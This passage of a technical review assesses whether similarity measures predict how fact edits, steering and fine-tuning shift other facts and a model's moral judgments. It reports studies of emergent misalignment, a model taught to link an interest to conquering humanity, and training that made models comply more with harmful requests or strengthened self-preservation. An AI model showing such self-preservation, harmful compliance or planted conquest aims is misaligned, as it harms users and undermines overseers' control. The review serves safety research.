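For each sentence x, p₀ is the model's prediction for the next word without steering, p_T is its prediction with steering, and D_KL is the divergence between them. The researchers adjust the steering strength so that every direction has the same K before comparing effects, and they include a random direction for reference. They note that an equal effect on neutral text doesn't guarantee equal disruption elsewhere. With this control, they found that the best direction for reading truthfulness or sentiment was not the best one for steering it.

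Steering pushes the state on every question, whereas an edit acts only to the extent that the keys overlap. To imitate a ROME edit by steering, a tester can multiply r by each token's key overlap and add the result to that token's state at the edited layer. This reproduces the edit exactly in models where the layer's output is simply added to the state. Adding r at full strength on a question about lying shows what would happen if the overlap were 1. If the answer still doesn't change, the edit probably won't change the model's verdict on lying, even if the overlap estimate is badly wrong.

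## How well these measures predict changes to other facts

A measure of separability helps a developer only if it predicts what an edit will do. Researchers have tested several measures by scoring pairs of facts in an unedited model, editing one fact in each pair, and checking how much the other changed. These tests cover only facts, but a measure that can't predict changes to facts probably won't predict changes to values either.

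### Related facts are not always the ones that change

In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) found no consistent relationship, across editing methods, between how closely a fact was related to an edited fact and how much the edit damaged it. They tested GPT-2 XL with a knowledge graph, a network in which about 30,000 facts link some 10,000 people, places and things, and used distance in the graph to measure how closely facts were related. They measured damage by the change in perplexity (how poorly the model predicts a text). After a single ROME edit, perplexity fell by 2.2 on facts one step away but rose by 4.7 on facts with no connection to the edited one.

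Their alternative, Graphical Impact Evaluation (GIE), links facts that have similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model. In this network, a single ROME edit raised perplexity by 1.1 on the nearest facts and lowered it by 1.0 on unconnected ones. They report that GIE detected 90% of the damage with 10% of the computation. But once the model was badly damaged, distance in this network made no difference either. After 50 ROME edits to randomly chosen facts, perplexity had risen by 981 one step away, 1,002 two steps away and 995 on unconnected facts. The researchers acknowledge that GIE doesn't capture all the damage.

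GIE is now mainly of historical interest, but GradSim and CLaRE share its premise that similarity between facts inside the model is a better predictor of which other facts an edit will change than how related the facts are in the world.

### GradSim and answers that should change

Qin and colleagues tested GradSim, the cosine between the gradients of two facts, with questions from the RippleEdits benchmark. They used ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. In their main example, an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria, and a related question asks what language he speaks. The right answer changes from English to Arabic. GradSim compares the two original facts, and the test is whether a higher score goes with a larger gain for "Arabic":

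$$\text{gain} = \log\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{Arabic})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{Arabic})}$$

The two probabilities are the ones the model gives to the new correct answer before and after the edit. Qin and colleagues also divided this gain by the gain on the edited fact itself, to allow for how well the edit had worked. As a more direct check, they sampled 50 answers to each question and counted how many contained the correct one.

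On questions whose answers should change, the correlation with GradSim was as high as 0.85 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). However, the results formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts almost nothing within either cluster. The result may therefore show mainly that GradSim predicts where an edit will carry over, which is useful but less than 0.85 suggests.

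RippleEdits also has questions whose answers should stay the same, such as who DiCaprio's mother is. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in these answers' probabilities. Cohen and colleagues found that many of these answers do change after edits with ROME, so GradSim apparently doesn't predict this damage. Qin and colleagues interpret the lack of correlation differently, as confirmation that GradSim is specific to ripple effects, because these answers are not supposed to change.

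This is the more important result for values, because most edits give no reason to change most moral verdicts, and a developer wants a warning if one will change anyway. The reasoning behind GradSim implies that such a warning should be possible, because answers with gradients similar to the old fact's should become less likely along with it. That would have produced a negative correlation on the questions whose answers should stay the same.

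The failures with negated questions show that a high GradSim can accompany errors. After the citizenship edit, both models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated facts had very similar gradients, and their probabilities rose together almost linearly. The paper's abstract associates such failures with very low GradSim, but its results on negation show the opposite. GradSim therefore seems to predict that two answers will change together, whether or not they should. An edited model could similarly start answering yes to both "Is it wrong to serve this dressing?" and "Is it fine to serve this dressing?"

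Edited models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. The gradient for this wrong answer was much closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. Low scores were also informative. When Qin and colleagues edited the bilingual model Baichuan in either Chinese or English and asked about the fact in the other language, GradSim was mostly near zero, and the edit rarely carried over.

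### CLaRE and the size of a change

Baser and colleagues compared GradSim with their own measure, CLaRE, which is the cosine similarity between two facts' hidden states. For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs of facts from a collection of 11,427. They edited one fact in each pair and used the other as an unedited control. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, and two methods that restrain the weight changes, RECT and PRUNE.

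They measured the change in the control fact in two ways. One was the absolute change in the log probability of its original answer. The other was the logit shift, the distance between the model's scores for every possible next token before and after the edit. They then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the pairs with higher similarity scores always show larger changes. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the five editing methods:

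| Model | Outcome | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Answer probability | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | Logit shift | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Answer probability | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J | Logit shift | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | Answer probability | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | Logit shift | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

CLaRE did better in all 30 comparisons, and its lead was largest in Llama 3, the newest of the three models. It was also 2.7 times faster to compute. These are strong results for a simple measure, but there are several reasons to expect it to do worse in practice.

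#### The choice of pairs

Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of logit shifts, measured in a trial with AlphaEdit. Most pairs of facts in their collection have a CLaRE score between 0.2 and 0.6, and they found very little change at scores below about 0.7. A random sample would therefore consist mostly of pairs with almost no change. Choosing pairs with a wider spread of outcomes makes any real relationship look stronger than it would in a random sample.

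A standard formula gives a sense of how much this can matter. Suppose two quantities have a correlation of r and a straight-line relationship, and someone selects cases so that the spread of the outcome is u times as large. The new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If the selection doubles the spread, a correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.76, and one of 0.63 becomes 0.85. Rank correlations don't follow this formula exactly, and the true value of u is unknown, so the formula can't be used to correct the published figures. But it suggests that CLaRE would do noticeably worse on an ordinary mix of facts. The finding that CLaRE predicts better than GradSim is more reliable, because both measures were tested on the same pairs and the selection should raise both correlations.

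Facts that share a subject may also account for some of the correlation. CLaRE uses the hidden state at the last token of the subject, so two facts about Audrey Hepburn will usually have nearly identical states. ROME and related methods also do most of their damage to facts about the edited subject. Checking only whether two facts share a subject might therefore predict the damage fairly well, but Baser and colleagues did not include this check in their comparison. CLaRE does find links that this check would miss. In one cluster of 1,149 closely linked facts in GPT-J, 88% of the links were between facts about different subjects.

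#### Size without direction

Both outcomes measure only the size of a change. An edit that makes the original answer to a control question twice as likely gets the same score as one that makes it half as likely. The control facts are just those that nobody edited, so a large change could be a correct consequence of the edit.

Another problem with the logit shift is that it can be large when no prediction has changed. Adding 0.1 to every token's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it would count as a shift of about 36 in Llama 3, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. The change in the answer's probability is a more meaningful outcome, and CLaRE's correlations with it are somewhat lower.

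Baser and colleagues describe CLaRE as an indicator of risk, not a firm prediction, and give examples of pairs with high scores and "minimal" effects. Changing Denmark's capital to London in GPT-2 XL hardly affected Sweden's capital, despite a CLaRE score of 0.88. But in another of these examples, changing the official language of the Italian Republic to French changed the log probability of "Dutch" for the Dutch Republic by 2.12, which is a factor of about eight in probability if the logarithms are natural. A change of this size could take the probability of answering "yes" to a moral question from 80% to 10%.

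Low scores were more dependable than high ones, since pairs with low similarity changed very little, with few exceptions. They are also more useful to a developer who wants to know which answers an edit is unlikely to change. But the threshold of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in every model. The most connected fact in GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship, has a score above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, or 11% of the collection. In Llama 3, the most connected fact has a score that high with only 89 others.

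#### Two sets of figures for Llama 3

To find the best layer for computing CLaRE, Baser and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer. They describe this as using the same models, editing methods and pairs as the main comparison. The main comparison uses layer 9 for Llama 3, so the correlations with the logit shift at that layer should match. They don't:

| Editing method | Main comparison | Layer analysis, layer 9 | Layer analysis, best layer |
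|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| MEMIT | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| PRUNE | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| RECT | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ROME | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The choice of layer can't explain the gap, because no layer in the second analysis reaches 0.8. The figures for the other models differ too. Those for GPT-2 XL are all lower in the second analysis, by up to 0.09, while some for GPT-J are lower and others higher. The two analyses most likely used different pairs or different runs of the edits, but Baser and colleagues don't explain the differences. The paper has other errors, such as swapping the average improvements for GPT-J and GPT-2 XL when describing the main results.

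Even CLaRE's lower figures for Llama 3 are well above GradSim's 0.39 to 0.47. The comparison isn't fair if the pairs differed, but the gap makes it less likely that CLaRE's lead is due to chance in one sample. A reasonable estimate for Llama 3 is therefore a correlation between 0.6 and 0.9 on pairs selected in this way.

### Scoring wanted and unwanted ripples separately

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, from June 2026, avoids mixing good and bad changes. For each edit, the researchers assembled a set of related facts that should change and a set of facts that should stay the same. If an edit moves an athlete to a new team, for example, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality should not.

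The positive ripple rate is the share of facts in the first set for which the edited model gives the new right answer. The negative ripple rate is the share of preserved facts that the model had right before the edit and answers differently afterward:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\text{related facts correctly updated}}{\text{all related facts}}, \qquad \mathrm{NRR} = \frac{\text{known preserved facts that changed}}{\text{all preserved facts}}$$

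If an edit correctly updates three of four related facts and disturbs two of five that should have stayed the same, the rates are 75% and 40%. The denominator of the negative rate, here 40%, includes facts the model never knew, so the rate understates the damage to a model that knew little before the edit.

The researchers tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, an edit updated 62.5% of the related facts and disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit disturbed the most, 71.2%, even though it is designed to protect existing facts. This fits the earlier evidence that damage is concentrated around the edited subject.

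They then looked for properties of the unedited model that might predict the two rates. One was the cosine between the edited fact's key and those of its neighbors. Another was a version of GradSim that used only the weights in the edited layer. The last was the density of the preserved facts, defined as

$$\lambda = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|k_j - \bar{k}\|^2\right)^{-1}$$

where k_j is the key of one preserved fact, k̄ is the average of these keys, and N is their number. Halving every key's distance from the average makes the density four times as high. For each property, the researchers sorted the edits into three equal groups, from low to high, and compared the average rates:

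| Property | Wanted ripples | Unwanted ripples |
|---|---|---|
| Key cosine | Most common at moderate similarity | More common at high similarity |
| Gradient cosine | More common at high similarity, for most methods | Only weakly related |
| Density of preserved facts | No comparable increase | Clearest increase with density |

The result for gradients agrees with that of Qin and colleagues, though it comes from a different model and more editing methods. There is now fairly good evidence that gradient similarity predicts desired updates better than it predicts damage.

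Density gave the clearest signal of damage, but unlike the other measures, it uses only the keys of the preserved facts and not the key of the edited fact. It can therefore identify a group of facts that is easy to disturb, but it gives every edit the same score for a fixed group. Density may also partly reflect how many of the preserved facts share a subject, since such facts have similar keys and are often about the edited subject too.

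This evidence is also coarser than the evidence for CLaRE, because comparing thirds shows whether a rate tends to rise but not how accurately one can predict the result of a particular edit. The researchers describe the patterns as correlations and did not include CLaRE among the properties they compared.

### Whether entanglement causes the damage

In all these tests, the similarity between facts came from ordinary training, so something else could explain both the similarity and the damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the causal claim more directly by changing the model and keeping everything else the same. They trained six small models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. The models differed in the share of training, from none to all, during which biology articles could update only a small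 reserved portion of the network. The larger this share, the further apart the model's hidden states for biology and other subjects became.

They then used three methods to make each model forget biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the best-separated subjects lost about four times less of their ability to predict other text under two of the methods. Under the third, they lost 1.3 times less, a difference within the margin of error. This is good evidence that separation reduces damage, although the training procedure might have changed other properties of the models too. The experiment also removed a whole field of knowledge, which is much more drastic than changing one fact.

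The evidence from ordinary fine-tuning is less encouraging. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo on new tasks and measured how much worse it became at predicting texts from its original training data. This decline had a correlation of only 0.02 with the similarity between the task's and the text's representations, and 0.06 with the similarity between their gradients, so neither measure was useful in practice. This doesn't contradict the results for CLaRE, because fine-tuning on a task changes weights throughout the model, whereas ROME writes one fact at one key. But it suggests that those results may not carry over to synthetic document fine-tuning, the method that implants beliefs most deeply.

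Jin and Ren predicted forgetting better by using records of what the model had forgotten after earlier training. A statistical model that assumes each text is forgotten with a fixed ease, and each task causes a fixed amount of forgetting, explained more than half of the variation. The language model forgot some texts more than others whatever it learned, which resembles the finding that dense groups of facts are easy to disturb. By checking 30 texts after a new task and comparing the results with those from earlier tasks, Jin and Ren could predict far better than chance which other texts the model would forget. Someone who edits facts could do the same by making a few dozen trial edits and recording which answers change.

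### Which measure leads for facts

CLaRE currently has the best evidence as a predictor of how much an edit will change another fact. It predicted this better than GradSim for every model and editing method tested, and a low CLaRE score is a fairly reliable sign that little will change. Most of this evidence comes from one study by CLaRE's developers, which used pairs of facts chosen to show a wide range of effects. GradSim is better tested for predicting whether a wanted update will carry over to other facts. Density has the clearest results for predicting unwanted changes to nearby facts, but only in GPT-J.

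These comparisons omit key overlap, although it has the strongest theoretical support of the measures for ROME edits. Hu and colleagues show that an edit can leave everything else at the edited layer unchanged only if its overlaps with all other stored facts are zero. The June 2026 study instead used the plain cosine between keys, which can be high even when the overlap is zero. A fair comparison would apply all four measures to the same randomly chosen pairs, record whether each answer became more or less likely, and report results separately for answers that should change and those that should not.

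## Whether these measures predict changes in values

Researchers could test these measures on values as they did on facts, by replacing the second fact in each pair with a moral question. A search found no such study, though several come close. Pope and colleagues looked for value shifts after factual edits but did not relate them to any measure of separability. Ripa and Davies edited moral judgments instead of facts, and *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) also edits a model's weights to change its ethical priorities directly.

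The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from steering and from fine-tuning on examples of a behavior, both of which usually change a model far more broadly than editing a single fact, such as which city is Australia's capital.

### Gradients and misaligned answers

The closest test of a gradient measure on values concerns emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that can follow narrow training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 and prompts unrelated to the training data. Each prompt came with one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length. The margin M is the log probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. Before any training, Nadaf calculated

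$$R_i = \langle \nabla M_i,\, u\rangle, \qquad u = -\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$$

where L is the model's error on the training data, u is the direction of the first training step, and M_i is the margin for one of 75 clusters of prompts. A positive score predicts that training will make the misaligned answers more likely. Unlike GradSim, this score depends on the new text that the model is about to learn.

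Nadaf then trained the model and measured the margins at six points, up to step 375. Changes in the margins had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the score, which is high for a calculation made before training. But the score mostly predicted which prompts were easy to move. Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material, which had caused far less misalignment in earlier research. Their scores had a correlation of 0.99 across prompts and differed by only about 7% in size. Ordinary chat data scored higher than insecure code.

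The score also didn't match what the models wrote. After training, judges rated as misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of free-form answers from the models trained on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% from those trained on the teaching version. A developer could use a score like this to decide which moral questions to watch, but it is much weaker evidence about which edit is dangerous.

### Some traits shift whatever the training

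Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found something similar for traits such as power-seeking, honesty and care for the user. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured the effect on 23 others. They then compared ways to predict these side effects, with the following rank correlations:

| Prediction based on | Correlation with side effects |
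|---|---|
| The same training in the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt that asks for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Training on examples of no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between the traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The side effect in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

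The average effect does not depend on which trait the model was trained on, yet it predicted as well as a prompt that asked for that trait. This fits Jin and Ren's finding that a model forgets some texts more easily than others, regardless of what it learns. A separability measure for values should therefore have to predict better than a simple baseline, such as how much each moral answer shifted after earlier edits.

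The last row of the table is bad news for any cosine, which is the same in either order. Knowing how much training on trait A changed trait B was little help in predicting how much training on B changed A. (After reinforcement learning, the effects were more symmetrical, with a correlation of 0.56.)

Intuition isn't a good substitute for these measures. Training the models to be cooperative made them comply more with harmful requests, the opposite of what one would expect from human psychology. Training them to claim sentience strengthened self-preservation, which was the largest effect of a benign trait on a worrying one. This case is also the closest of these to changing a belief, and its result agrees with those of *Consciousness Cluster*.

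The result for system prompts suggests that a developer could check a factual edit quickly by putting the new fact in the prompt, asking the moral questions, and seeing which answers change. This should work best for shifts that follow from the fact's content, such as a new verdict on the salad dressing. It can't reveal shifts caused by damage to the weights, because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

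### Finding a direction for a value

Other measures need a direction in the model's activation space that represents the value. The usual method for traits comes from Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025). They prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then its opposite. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or fail to show the intended trait, and the persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two remaining sets. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues write in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) that researchers can use these vectors to steer models, monitor fine-tuning and filter out unsafe training data. Monitoring is the most relevant to edits because it treats movement along the vector as a sign that the trait is changing.

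A direction is useful for prediction only if it stays valid as the model changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humor at 17 points in the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. If a direction stays valid through that much training, it should also stay valid after a few factual edits, though perhaps not after thousands.

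The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they steered the same traits. So two vectors can have low cosine similarity and still affect behavior in similar ways.

#### Which estimate to use

Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of probing and steering shows how much the choice of estimate matters. In their three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment scored a random example of the concept higher than a random counterexample 96% to 98% of the time. But for truthfulness, steering along the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference, with the same side effects on neutral text.

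The gap was less clear for sentiment. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them steered 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for detection and steering.

These results suggest using the mean difference to predict value shifts. Sadeghi and Becker also tried a simple model in which a push changes behavior only to the extent that it points along the mean difference. This correctly predicted which directions would steer best in all six combinations of language model and concept. The two-factor formula for a ROME edit makes a similar assumption. However, Sadeghi and Becker did not test whether steering truthfulness changes sentiment, so their results don't show whether those two concepts are separable.

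#### Directions for what a model reports and what it does

A direction may affect a model's stated values but not its choices. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, steered Llama 3.3 70B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many simpler components. They chose one set of features by searching for labels such as "narcissistic", and another by comparing the model's activations when it answered as a manipulative person and as a kind one. They then gave the steered model a personality questionnaire and 12 questions about what it would do in particular situations. Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher scores are more antisocial:

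| Condition | Questionnaire | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Features chosen by label | 2.96 | 1.33 |
| Features chosen by comparison | 3.31 | 2.15 |
| Prompt to be Machiavellian | 4.66 | 4.83 |

The features chosen by label changed the model's descriptions of itself but not its answers about what it would do. A developer who wants to protect both stated values and moral judgments may therefore need a separate direction for each.

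The model became more willing to exploit people under the features chosen by comparison. For example, its score for reporting a colleague's error to get ahead rose from 2 to 4. But its scores on both questions about deception stayed at 1, which suggests that exploitation and deception are partly separable. The deception questions can detect a change, since at least one of their scores must have risen under the Machiavellian prompt. The average for that prompt was above 4.33, the highest possible if both had stayed at 1.

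Berg and Lulla's other evidence is weaker. In a game where the model could mislead another player, it gave the same answers in every condition, even under the Machiavellian prompt, so the game may not detect dishonesty in this model. In moral dilemmas where harm did little good, the share of harmful choices rose from 20% to 48% when they steered toward the antisocial features, but it also rose to 40% when they steered away from them. That looks more like disruption than a change in values, and they didn't steer in a random direction for comparison. They also ran each condition only five times.

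Even a direction that changes moral answers may represent more than morality. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used sentences for which human ratings of morality and grammar were unrelated, but in several open models the two ratings were correlated. A direction built from approving and disapproving texts could also represent other kinds of goodness, much as SAME's safety direction probably represents refusal more than moral judgment.

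### When the angle between two directions misleads

The cosine between two directions can be high for a reason that has little to do with either concept. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, studied two ways models change their answers. A model yields if it abandons a correct answer because the user objects without giving a reason, and it updates if it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. Across four models and four datasets, the cosine between the yielding and updating directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84.

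The two behaviors often changed together. Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure reduced yielding on a fact-checking dataset by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced updating by about 50 points. Ma and colleagues then removed the part each direction shared with the other and steered with what was left. They counted a setting as selective if it did not increase yielding but increased updating, whether the evidence came as a reference note or as the user's own claim. The number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. Most of the gain came from two of the four models, and in Llama 3.1 the number fell from 2 to 1. Making the directions orthogonal helped somewhat but didn't reliably separate the behaviors.

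The high cosines may also be partly an artifact of how Ma and colleagues estimated the two directions. They compared activations after a follow-up message with activations without one, so both directions include whatever changes when a model gets any follow-up.

Hunter and colleagues found a large shared component of this kind in an earlier version of their experiment. For each of 24 traits, they measured how fine-tuning moved a model's activations on neutral prompts. All 276 cosines between these movements were positive, even for traits that behave as opposites, and the component common to all 24 made up about half of each movement. After they removed it, the movements for opposite traits still pointed no further apart than those for random pairs. Subtracting the common component is therefore a sensible first step, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining angles reflect behavior.

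Small overlaps can be misleading too. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 1,000 documents about a fictional alien who studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. The documents alone didn't make the model express either interest. But when the researchers steered it toward an interest in quantum mechanics, it also expressed the aim of conquest in up to 90% of its answers. The same kind of steering never had this effect in a model not trained on the documents. The researchers got similar results with two other invented characters.

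They then removed the direction for conquest from the steering vector, which left the two directions at right angles. Steering with the resulting vector still brought out the aim of conquest in up to 80% of answers. These are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength, so the typical effect was smaller. Still, they show that two behaviors can be linked even when their directions are at right angles.

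This matters most for synthetic document fine-tuning. Documents that treat xanthan gum as poisonous might also describe diners who distrust regulators, and so create a link between the two that no measure could have found in the original model. A link can also form across documents. When one set of Hahm and colleagues' documents paired behaviors A and B, and another paired B and C, training the model on A also led it to show C. A tester should therefore check for links both before and after the document training. A single ROME edit has much less opportunity to create such a link, because it writes one association at one layer.

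Right angles between concepts may even make a warranted change in verdict more likely. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the angles between concepts to predict which combinations a model would get wrong, for example in questions that require two facts. Models failed more often when the concepts' directions were similar than when they were close to right angles. These tests covered facts and artificial commands, not values. But to reach a new verdict on the dressing, a model has to combine a fact about xanthan gum with a principle about harm. If the same pattern holds there, a cosine near zero could mean that the model will combine the two correctly and change its verdict if the fact warrants it.

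### Results from one model may not hold in another

Even a measure that works in one model may give the wrong answer in the next. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and used 18 datasets to measure the effects on everything else. They summarized the side effects as

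$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

where P is the set of datasets outside the target behavior and y_d is the model's score on dataset d. Squaring the changes prevents a rise on one dataset from canceling out a fall on another.

Their hallucination results come closest to a factual intervention. Steering models to stick to the text they were given moved Gemma 2 2B toward left-leaning political statements and Llama 3.1 8B toward right-leaning ones. The largest political shifts from hallucination steering were 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Removing the tendency to refuse lowered scores on everyday moral questions by as much as 26%, and the effect was severe in Llama but negligible in Qwen 2.5 7B.

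Side effects also varied with the steering method. Two methods for reducing unsupported claims in Llama had opposite effects on whether it contradicted the text in its prompt. Siu and colleagues conclude that side effects depend on the combination of method, model and target behavior. A score that compares only two concepts does not account for the method, so it could not have predicted both results. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, so they were again a poor indicator of moral shifts.

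This seems to conflict with Hunter and colleagues' finding that other models gave the best predictions, but a correlation of 0.71 across hundreds of pairs of traits allows many exceptions. Two of their three models were also versions of the same Qwen model, and all three learned from the same examples, whereas Siu and colleagues had to estimate a new direction in each model. Results from another model are therefore a reasonable guide to the overall pattern of side effects, but not to whether a particular edit will change a particular judgment.

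### Which measure is the best bet

A useful predictor should depend on what the edit writes and on the value in question, and it should have predicted real outcomes. None of the candidates fully meets all of these conditions:

| Measure | Depends on the new fact | Depends on the value | Tested on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLaRE | No | Only through the question's wording | Facts only |
| GradSim | No | Yes, through the original moral answer | Facts only |
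| Key overlap | No | Only through the question's wording | No |
| Cosine between a fact and a value direction | Yes, if the fact's direction represents the change | Yes | Not for facts and values |
| Key overlap times projection on a value direction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient score for the first training step | Yes | Yes | Misaligned answers in one model |
| Moral questions with the new fact in the prompt | Yes | Yes | A similar method, for traits |

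CLaRE has the best record for facts, but it takes no account of what the edit writes. For a ROME edit, the best bet is probably to combine the gradient score with key overlap. Let M_q be the log odds that the model answers "wrong" to a moral question q, and let Δ be the edit's change to the weight matrix W. The predicted change in M_q is

$$\langle \nabla_W M_q,\, \Delta\rangle = \sum_t p(k_*,k_t)\; g_t^{T} r$$

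The sum runs over the tokens of the question. For each token t, p is the key overlap, r is the change the edit makes to the output for its own subject, and g_t measures how M_q responds to the layer's output at that token. This is Nadaf's score with the actual edit in place of the first training step. It improves on the two-factor formula because g_t includes the effect of later layers and doesn't require a separate value direction.

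Suppose only one token matters, and the full edit at that token would raise the log odds of answering "wrong" by 4. With a typical overlap of one eightieth, the predicted rise is 0.05, which would take the probability of that answer from 80% to just under 81%. With an overlap of 1, the probability would rise above 99%.

The formula assumes that small changes have proportional effects, so it should work best for questions that don't mention the edited subject, such as the one about lying to a friend. Those are also the questions where any shift is most likely to be unwarranted. For questions that name xanthan gum, the change at the edited layer is too large to rely on this assumption, so it makes more sense to ask the edited model directly.

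This score is preferable to a projection on a fixed direction because the projection could miss effects that arise in later layers. Nadaf found a set of directions that carried broad misalignment. Removing them from the model's activations throughout training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. Removing the same directions from the weight updates made no difference. An edit that adds nothing along a value direction could therefore still change the value in later layers.

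The score saves little work for a developer with only a few edits, because calculating r is most of the work of making a ROME edit. The developer can instead make the edits and ask each edited model the moral questions. The score saves more work when there are many edits. Testing 1,000 edits on 500 questions takes 500,000 answers, while the score needs only 500 gradient calculations, one per question, which the developer can reuse for every edit.

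Nobody seems to have tested this score on values, and it could fail as Nadaf's did, by predicting little beyond which questions have answers that shift easily. A fair test would use randomly chosen edits, compare the score with how much each question's answer shifts on average after other edits, and check whether the score predicts the direction of a shift as well as its size. Yes-or-no answers would miss changes like those Pope and colleagues found in free text, so M_q should sometimes compare two full answers, as Nadaf's margin does.

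The score doesn't suit synthetic document fine-tuning, which changes weights in small steps throughout the model and can create new links. The best available guide for this method is probably a trial run. Hunter and colleagues' results suggest that it would help to train another model on the same documents, see which of its moral answers change, and then ask the real model the same questions after its training.
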